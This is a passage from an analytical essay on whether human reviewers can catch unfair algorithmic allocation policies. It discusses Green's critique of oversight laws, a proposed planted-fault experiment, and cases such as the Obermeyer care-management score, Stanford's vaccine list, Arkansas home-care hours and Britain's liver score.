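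Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to identify the bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions unaided.

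His second criticism is that the requirement itself does harm. It gives the public "a false sense of security", which lets an agency adopt a tool that nobody would accept without a human check. It also shifts blame away from those who chose to use the tool. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation, though they themselves had chosen to use the software. The chief himself said it was wrong 96% of the time.

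Some experimental evidence supports the worry about false security. Harvard Kennedy School's *It's fair for us* summarises an experiment in which 113 women read about a company that picked men for 70% of its interviews although the female candidates were equally qualified. Some of the women also read that the company had diversity programmes. According to the study's title, such structures "cause women to legitimize discrimination". A note saying a manager has reviewed a policy for fairness might well have the same effect on donors, callers and mothers.

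Green wants an agency's leaders to justify an algorithm before adopting it, rather than simply remove human oversight. His proposal has two stages. First, the agency writes a report showing that the use should not be banned outright, that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm is trustworthy. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the report must also include evidence that they can, drawn from experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. Second, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

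Green's critique doesn't cover policy-level sign-off. In a footnote, he defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, and distinguishes it from institutional ways of governing algorithms. A manager who changes the reward function is also doing what Green recommends to agencies that distrust an algorithm, which is to fix it instead of counting on staff to override it.

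One could also reply that Green's reading of the evidence is somewhat one-sided. He gives the Allegheny result only half a sentence, though it comes from staff doing their own jobs. If people can correct a system when they have independent information, the lesson is to supply that information. Green could rightly answer that being able to correct a system sometimes, under the right conditions, falls well short of the blanket assurance in the laws he surveyed.

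Neither reply refutes his point about blame. ARMMAN's service call manager did not build the prediction model, but if the policy harms a group, the people who built the model could blame the manager for signing off.

### Is public approval any better?

Green's proposal is itself an approval gate, with several of the usual weaknesses. The reviewers would depend on a report written by the agency that wants the algorithm. Green would require agencies to prove that front-line staff can oversee the algorithm, but he gives no comparable evidence that councillors or members of the public can spot a bad one, and he acknowledges that robust public participation "remains an open challenge". He also argues that effective oversight would make an unjust tool harder to oppose, but a public vote in the tool's favour would surely do the same.

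The lung allocation rule is a warning here. OPTN normally consults the public on its proposals, yet the simulation's blood-type error got through.

His gate improves on a manager's signature in some ways. The agency has to prove its case, so doubt counts against adoption, and refusal is a real option. Leaders put their names to the decision, and they are harder to scapegoat than a caller or a call manager. People outside the organisation may also object to the aim itself, for example by asking why a health programme maximises listening. These advantages concern accountability, but nobody seems to have tested whether outsiders are better at noticing a fault in a table.

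### Which findings carry over to whole policies

The mismatch of skills between manager and model applies fully when a manager tries to judge whether a call would really raise Bhavna's chance of listening to 25%, because the model draws on thousands of records that the manager hasn't seen. It applies much less when a manager decides whether high-risk women should get more of the calls, because that depends on what the programme is for, and the model has no advantage there.

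Time pressure is also less relevant to policy sign-off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of a hiring system to warn that problems may go undetected when there are many applicants and little time to oversee each one. Sierra Leone's pharmacists had this problem, but a manager who reviews one policy every ten weeks does not. However, five reviews a year give the manager little practice, and they may never learn which of their reviews were mistaken.

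The Allegheny result is the most hopeful one about case review, but it probably doesn't apply well to managers approving a policy. A manager's table comes from the same database as the model, so it contains no independent facts for checking the model's output. Callers and hospital supervisors do have such facts, which is a reason to ask them about a policy before approving it.

Automation bias persists in a different form. The manager may no longer be deferring to a recommendation about Asha, but could still defer to the what-if preview and any warning attached to it, since these are also automated outputs. The lung committee relied on its faulty forecast in much the same way.

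In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italians, and these preferences influenced choices as much with an AI as without one. Such bias matters more in a health programme because a manager's bias, once in the reward function, affects everyone in the programme, whereas a recruiter's affects only the applicants that recruiter sees.

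The hardest problem is that reviewers may share the assumptions behind a policy. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps in judging that a decision is discriminatory. The reviewer first works out what the just decision would have been, then explains why the real one differs. A reviewer with the wrong idea of the just decision never reaches the second step. ARMMAN's experts helped define engagement, so they are unlikely to see a fault in a policy that maximises it, even with more time and better tables.

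### A test with planted faults

Giving reviewers policies with known faults and seeing what they catch could settle these arguments. Jakob and colleagues have built a similar test for single decisions. Their participants first learned a company's rule for pay raises, which was that an employee deserves one if the average of three scores is above 3.5. They had to predict 18 of 20 decisions correctly before going on. They then saw 256 decisions, each with a name, a photograph and the scores, and flagged those that might be biased. In the first study, with 247 participants, 64 of the decisions were unjust because half the deserving women got no raise and half the undeserving men got one.

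Because the researchers knew which decisions were unjust, they could separate two things that a simple count of complaints mixes up. Sensitivity is how well someone tells unjust decisions from just ones. Response bias is how readily that person flags anything at all. With H for the share of faulty cases flagged, F for the share of sound cases flagged, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve,

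sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose one manager flags 80% of unfair policies and 40% of fair ones, while another flags 50% and 14%. Both distinguish unfair policies from fair ones about equally well (d′ is about 1.1), but the first is more willing to flag a policy (c is −0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second). Training in how to read the tables might raise d′. A manager who is only reluctant to complain needs different help, such as a more realistic idea of how common faults are.

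Jakob and colleagues found that expectations mainly affected response bias. People were more likely to flag a decision that fitted the familiar pattern, in which a woman is refused a raise or a man is favoured, whether or not it was unjust. They also flagged refusals more readily than raises. A call manager may likewise scrutinise groups known to be poor and overlook victims who don't fit the expected pattern, or notice who went without calls but not who got calls they didn't need. In the pilot, men were somewhat better than women at telling just from unjust decisions, so belonging to the disadvantaged group doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will be better at spotting unfairness.

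For allocation policies, each reviewer would get perhaps 40 packs, each with ten weeks of tables and a what-if preview. A simulator would produce them, so the organisers would know every woman's true chance of a call. Thirty policies would be sound and ten would have a planted fault:

| Planted fault | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| A small language group has half the normal chance of a call | Tell a real shortfall from bad luck |
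| Most high-risk women have no chance, though their group's total is high | Look behind the total |
| Poorly schooled women without their own phone get nothing | Combine two traits |
| The simulation allows repeat calls within 12 weeks | Check the preview against the firm rules |
| The reward contradicts the programme's written priorities | Question the objective |

The organisers would randomly assign reviewers to see individual women's files, the plain tables, or the tables with chance ranges and histograms. Some packs should carry a false warning or a false reassurance, and some reviewers should get no hint that anything might be wrong. Jakob and colleagues told their participants that there had been complaints. Real managers usually won't hear complaints, so a test with that prompt would probably overstate how vigilant they are in everyday work.

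False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. If one real policy in ten is unfair, the manager who flags 80% of unfair policies and 40% of fair ones will flag 44 policies out of 100, of which 8 are unfair. The more reluctant manager will flag about 18, of which 5 are unfair. If checking a flag takes an afternoon and a group loses ten weeks of calls when a fault is missed, the first manager is the better one, despite raising more false alarms.

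The experiment should also compare the reviewers with a simple program. Under equal treatment, the language group of 40 women would get about 13 calls in ten weeks. A program that flags the policy whenever they get 9 or fewer would catch a halved chance of a call about 86% of the time and wrongly flag about 14% of fair policies. The reluctant manager has the same false-alarm rate but catches the fault only 50% of the time. The program couldn't use this cut-off for every group, because with 32 such groups it would wrongly flag nearly every fair policy. But if managers do worse than a properly adjusted program at finding faults that can be listed in advance, the program should check for those faults, and the managers should spend their time on the objective and on faults nobody thought to list.

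The Joint Research Centre's professionals showed that noticing a fault is not enough. Reviewers should also say whether they would approve, reject or pilot each policy, and write a directive to fix any fault. The organisers can then run the directive through WHIRL to see whether the fault shrinks. This would identify managers who notice that high-risk women are missing out but write an instruction that helps only those already near the front.

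The main difficulty would be finding enough reviewers, because a programme like mMitra may have only one service call manager. Fifty people from several programmes would give 500 judgements of faulty policies, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 4 percentage points if the judgements were independent. The estimate would be somewhat less precise in practice because each person makes ten judgements. Starting with laypeople, as Green suggests, would help to weed out bad table designs cheaply. No woman would lose a call, since all the policies are simulated. A programme could also continue the test by including an occasional faulty pack in its routine reviews, provided that somebody makes sure the callers never receive one that a reviewer has approved.

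## What review caught and missed in running programmes

Reviewers in running programmes have already received faulty policies, though nobody planted the faults as a test. These cases are harder to interpret than an experiment because no one knows how many faults went unnoticed. But they include pressures that a simulation leaves out, such as tight deadlines, angry staff and managers who may have known about a problem and gone ahead anyway.

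### Doctors and the cost score

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

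The algorithm was a learned model that turned a year of insurance claims into a risk score. The hospital automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who saw further information from each patient's records and considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The model did not use race, but it predicted the cost of care. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses because they got less care, so even accurate cost predictions understated their relative need. Replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill, would have raised the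 Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The doctors should have been well placed to correct this. They had each patient's chart, which is the kind of independent information that probably helped the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who really enrolled with those whom other methods would have chosen:

| Method of choosing the same number of patients | Black patients | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
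|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Actual enrolment, after the doctors' screening | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Most predicted illnesses among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Most predicted illnesses overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share by 8.6 points over a random draw, but the doctors raised it by only 0.9. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because a difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

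The right-hand column suggests why. The enrolled patients were no sicker than a random draw would have been, so the doctors were not selecting the sickest patients of any race. They may have had good reasons, since the comparison leaves out practical matters such as which clinics took part. Still, the doctors had access to the charts and did not use them to correct the score. A doctor who opens the file of a Black patient with five illnesses and a middling score can see that the patient is ill, but cannot see from that file that white patients with the same score tend to be healthier.

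*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment, and that compliance teams may not have known how to audit for it. A table for the whole policy would have exposed the gap between Black and white patients only if it counted their illnesses at each score. An approver who compared costs would have found the algorithm fair, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The industry also relied on cost, which the Society of Actuaries used to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

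It took outside researchers with unusual access to find the fault, and they published it roughly four years after the last of these records. The company then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. Working with the researchers, it changed the model to predict a mixture of health and cost and kept the rest of the model the same, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. As with a reward function, most of the harm came from one decision about what to aim for.

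### Seven residents in 5,000 doses

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine's first allotment of COVID-19 vaccine was 5,000 doses, far fewer than its number of staff. It ranked staff with a formula that gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, stress that people wrote the formula's instructions and that it used no machine learning. According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, staff earned points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, for how common COVID-19 was in their job and department, and under state guidelines.

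Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and at Stanford many were treating COVID-19 patients. Most fell between the two age bands. They also rotate between units, so they had no assigned location and got no priority for one, as a chief resident explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). The list included only seven of about 1,300 residents and fellows, but also some senior doctors working from home.

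A resident who helped organise the protest told NPR that the results of Stanford's vaccine allocation formula "were reviewed multiple times by people" (NHPR, *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents*, 2020). The chair of paediatrics, Mary Leonard, explained that most residents were in the first 10,000 places, and leaders did not realise that almost none were in the first 5,000. A reviewer who checked the longer list would have found nothing wrong. The formula was the same and only the number of doses differed, so testing it with a smaller supply would have exposed the problem.

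Whether anyone warned the leaders before the release is disputed. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) and NHPR give these accounts:

- The chief residents wrote on Thursday 17 December that, as they understood it, somebody had identified the error on Tuesday and leaders had decided not to revise the list.
- The chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to comment on whether leaders knew. He said that the lists were "intended for review" but became public and people took them as final, and that corrections began on Thursday morning.
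- In their apology on Friday, when the first doses went out, the leaders said they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors".

The apology is consistent with the residents' account, but also with a slow response that began on Thursday, so an earlier warning is plausible but not established. The approval process failed on either account, because the list went out either after leaders knew about the fault, as the residents say, or before its review was complete, as Sehgal says. A signed record of who approved the release, and when, would have settled the question.

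The residents could have found the fault in minutes if asked. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher at Harvard, suggested to Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have sent staff the tool and let them enter their job, age and level of training. But one resident told the Stanford Daily that residents, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision.

Stanford dropped the formula on the evening of the protest without another method ready. One doctor told the San Francisco Chronicle (republished by Government Technology) that the hospital "turned into a free-for-all" in which staff queued until the doses ran out. By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. Departments now named the people at highest risk, and exposure at work counted for more. Stanford also set up a governance committee and published a daily count of vaccinations.

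Two neighbouring health systems avoided the problem. UCSF brought together doctors, administrators and experts in ethics and equity, who put everyone working in the riskiest areas, including cleaners, into one priority group. Kaiser Permanente never considered using an algorithm. A formula that gave enough points for treating COVID-19 patients would also have put the residents near the front, so these cases don't prove that committees are better than formulas.

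The leaders also had a choice to make about the formula's aim. Age raises the risk of dying from COVID-19 so steeply that a hospital trying only to prevent deaths among its staff would give age a lot of weight. A hospital trying to prevent infections or keep its wards open would favour exposed staff. Ross and Brodwin report that the formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths, but none of these accounts describes the leaders choosing that aim.

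### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state switched to a formula, which again involved no machine learning. Nurses still interviewed people, but software used the answers to sort them into categories, each with a set number of hours that nurses could not change. Colin Lecher's 2018 report in The Verge, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

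Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed errors that neither the nurses nor the people they assessed could have seen. The software left out a provision for diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2018, more than two years after the formula was introduced, a state court blocked it because the state had approved it without giving the public proper notice. The court did not base its decision on the coding errors.

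Reading the written formula would not have exposed those errors, because the software departed from it. Statistics on hours might not have helped much either, because the formula cut many people's hours by design and one more group with a cut would not have stood out. A better check would have been to calculate the hours by hand for a few invented people, one for each major diagnosis, and compare the results with the software's.

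Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to overseeing such systems (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025). It argues that overseers need real power to modify, suspend or end a system, and that people who receive benefits should have a say from before its adoption until well after launch. Arkansas's nurses had no such power over the formula, even though they met the people whose hours it cut.

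### Britain's liver score

Since 2018, Britain has used a national score to decide who is offered most livers from deceased donors. Statistical models fitted to past patients' records estimate how long each patient would live over the next five years with the donated liver and without it. The liver is generally offered first to the patient with the largest difference. Transplant experts designed the scheme and reviewed simulations of it before launch. In the simulations, fewer patients died on the waiting list.

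An example with invented numbers shows what the five-year limit does:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant, out of 5 years | 3.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Expected survival with a transplant, out of 5 years | 4.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Score (the difference) | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The liver allocation score doesn't count survival beyond five years, so it ignores most of the benefit to a younger patient who might gain thirty years from a transplant. Attia and colleagues reported in The Lancet Healthy Longevity in 2024 that the score tends to rank older patients ahead of younger ones who are just as ill. Patients with liver cancer can also lose out. If the rest of the liver still works fairly well, the model may predict that they will survive for some time without a transplant, although the cancer could meanwhile spread and make a transplant impossible.

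The problem with age became widely known in 2023, more than five years after launch, when Madhumita Murgia wrote in the Financial Times about a young woman's long wait. The limit was never secret, and anyone could have calculated its effect on a 30-year-old. Reviewers who check whether deaths on the waiting list have fallen have no reason to make that calculation. The limit is also a judgement about how much a young person's later life should count, though it looks like a technical detail because models need some time horizon.

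### Faults that people caught in time

Verma and colleagues' review of the SAHELI project gives a rare published example of testing that caught problems. They report that ARMMAN was as involved as the researchers in validating the system's outputs, and that the testing uncovered problems in the chain of software that produced the weekly lists. The team responded with better documentation, clearer communication and stricter test goals.

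The account of the joint testing with ARMMAN's staff doesn't say what the faults were, how many there were or whether any woman would have missed a call because of them, so the example supports joint testing but doesn't show how much it helps. ARMMAN's staff were probably useful testers because they know what a sensible list looks like. A programmer may not notice that an entry is for a woman who gave birth months ago, which a caller would recognise at once.

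At COVAX, the international programme that shared out COVID-19 vaccines among countries, staff used an algorithm to propose how many doses each country should get, and a standing group of independent experts had to validate each proposal. At first the method allocated doses largely by population and ignored vaccine that countries had bought for themselves, so some well-supplied countries received doses while others had hardly any. For October 2021, COVAX changed the method to favour countries with few other sources, but deliveries had begun in February, so the change came too late to prevent the earlier harm. Checking each proposal against the agreed method would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the method.

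Faults that testers find before launch are seldom publicly reported, because nobody has been harmed and there is no lawsuit or protest for a newspaper to cover. UCSF's committee made the news mainly because the formula at nearby Stanford had failed.

Published cases are a poor guide to how often review works. Suppose reviewers stop 80 of 100 faulty policies, but programmes publish only 2 of those catches. Outsiders discover and report 5 of the 20 that get through. Anyone reading the published record would count two catches and five misses, and conclude that review usually fails. The record would also omit the other 15 faulty policies, which would still be doing harm.

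### How a shortfall can grow

A sound approval can go out of date because staff, patients and medical standards change, and because the policy affects the records that its later versions learn from. Zhao points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in that group, which then seems to justify giving it even fewer.

The numbers in this example are invented. A programme splits 100 calls a round between two equally large groups of lapsed women, Marathi speakers and speakers of other languages. In both groups, a call raises a woman's chance of listening by 30 percentage points. The old policy happened to give Marathi speakers 70 of the calls.

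The software estimates the gain in each group from the latest round. It pulls estimates based on few calls towards zero, which is a common and sensible precaution against being misled by a lucky handful:

estimated gain = observed gain × calls ÷ (calls + 20).

After each round, the programme moves 10 calls to the group with the higher estimate. To rule out chance variation, suppose the observed gain is exactly 30 points every time.

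| Round | Calls to Marathi speakers | Calls to others | Estimated gain, Marathi speakers | Estimated gain, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 23 points | 18 points |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 24 points | 15 points |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 25 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 25 points | no data |

By the fourth round, one group has lost all its calls, although calls worked equally well in both groups. If the programme had started with 50 calls for each group, both estimates would have been about 21 points and no calls would have moved.

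A manager who reviewed every round would probably have approved each step. The estimates always favoured the change, and the case for it seemed to get stronger as the gap grew from 5 points to 9, then to nearly 15. The only warning would have been the shrinking number of calls behind the second estimate.

Software that treats early results as reliable can make the same mistake through bad luck. If calls bring back three in ten women on average, 10 calls will bring back one woman or none about 15% of the time. If the policy then stops calling the group, there will be no new results to show that the low count was a fluke. An estimate that is too high through good luck tends to be corrected, because the policy makes more calls to the group and the extra results bring the estimate down.

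The remedy is to reserve some calls for every group and choose the women at random within each group. This loses some listeners if one group really does benefit less. Suppose a call raises the listening rate by 10 percentage points in that group and 30 in the others. Reserving 20 of every 100 calls for that group then loses about 4 listeners a round, which seems acceptable for finding out whether it benefits less.

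The care-management score may have had a similar feedback loop. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who got a place would tend to cost more, and so score higher the following year, while an equally ill patient who missed out would not. The researchers did not measure whether this happened.

### What to monitor

Zhao's list of things to monitor after launch includes who gets what, outcomes by group, overrides and changes in the quality of the data. Complaints belong on it too. For a programme like mMitra, the list might look like this, with limits that are only illustrations:

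| What to monitor | Compare it with | Start a new review if |
|---|---|---|
| Calls by group | The preview that the manager approved | A large group gets less than three quarters of its forecast calls over eight weeks |
| Women eligible by group | The previous month | A group shrinks by a fifth with no known cause |
| Gain from calls by group | Similar women chosen at random to go without a call | The gain falls below a margin fixed beforehand |
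| Overrides | The group affected and the reason given | Most of them correct the same kind of mistake, or they stop altogether |
| Complaints | Answers from a random sample of women who got no call | Two unconnected people describe the same fault |

The second row guards against a fault that might not show in the first. If a phone company stopped sending listening records from one district, all the women there would seem to have stopped listening, and SAHELI's six-week rule would eventually drop them from the eligible pool. The share of eligible women called would still look normal, because the dropped women would be missing from both the count of calls and the count of eligible women.

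Complaints are useful only when people can tell they have lost something. Stanford's residents learned of the list within days, knew one another and could gather outside the hospital. People in Arkansas noticed because they had previously received more hours. A patient who wasn't selected because of the cost score had little chance of finding out, and a mother whom SAHELI doesn't select doesn't know that she might have had a call. A lack of complaints from such people means very little. Telephoning twenty of them a month would cost little, and some would mention things missing from the data, such as a handset shared by the whole family.

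Outcomes take longest to show a problem, so they shouldn't be the only trigger for a review, and some reviews should happen regardless of the figures. Stanford's formula became unacceptable when leaders applied it to 5,000 doses instead of 10,000, and monitoring past results would not have predicted that. The people who approved a policy should therefore review it again when the number of callers changes, a new district joins, the model is retrained or a new exclusion rule is added. Approval could also lapse after a fixed period, such as six months, so that someone has to decide whether to continue.

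### Returning to the old policy

When a review confirms that a policy treats a group unfairly, the possible responses listed in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) include fixing the algorithm, having people check that groups get fair treatment, and abandoning the algorithm. The care-management company began fixing its algorithm. The weak results of the doctors' screening are a reason not to rely on human checks alone. Stanford abandoned its algorithm and let departments name the staff at highest risk.

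Going back to the old policy is the quickest response if that policy still works. Sierra Leone's medicines agency could have returned to its spreadsheet within a quarter. Stanford had no old policy to return to, and its doctors ended up in a queue. A programme should keep running its old policy in the background on current data for as long as it might need to go back.

The old policy may also be worse. The American lung network amended its new rule for patients with type O blood instead of restoring the old one, and so kept the fall in deaths on the waiting list. For a call programme, fully returning to the old policy makes sense if the new one is doing serious harm and the old one was safer for the people harmed. If the problem is confined to one group, the programme can reserve calls for that group while it fixes the policy, and leave everyone else's calls unchanged.

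Suspending a policy should be easier than starting it. At 1,000 calls a week, a programme that waits a month for its committee to meet could misdirect up to 4,000 calls. One named person should be able to suspend the policy the same day and explain afterwards, with the committee's approval needed only to restart it. If the alarm is false, the programme loses a few days of a somewhat better policy.

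### Who found the fault

Staff found faults when they tested the software themselves or had figures that could show the problem. Outsiders found most of the faults in the aim or in what a model predicted. The people affected were fastest to find faults when they could see the result and compare it with what they had expected. The table covers the cases where it is reasonably clear who found the fault.

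| Found by | Case | Kind of rule | What reviewers had seen | Time in use before the fault became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | SAHELI's software faults | Learned model | The system's outputs, checked jointly with ARMMAN | None reported; found in testing |
| Staff | US lung allocation | Formula using statistical predictions | A simulation by patient group, then monthly figures | About four months |
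| Outside researchers | US care management | Learned model | One patient's chart at a time | Roughly four years or more |
| Outside researchers and those affected | UK liver offering | Formula using statistical predictions | Simulations before launch | About five years |
| Those affected | Stanford's vaccine list | Hand-written formula | The ranked list, though perhaps not the first 5,000 places alone | Less than a week; leaders may have known earlier |
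| Those affected, through their lawyers | Arkansas home-care hours | Hand-written formula | One person's assessment at a time, with no power to change the hours | Within about two years |
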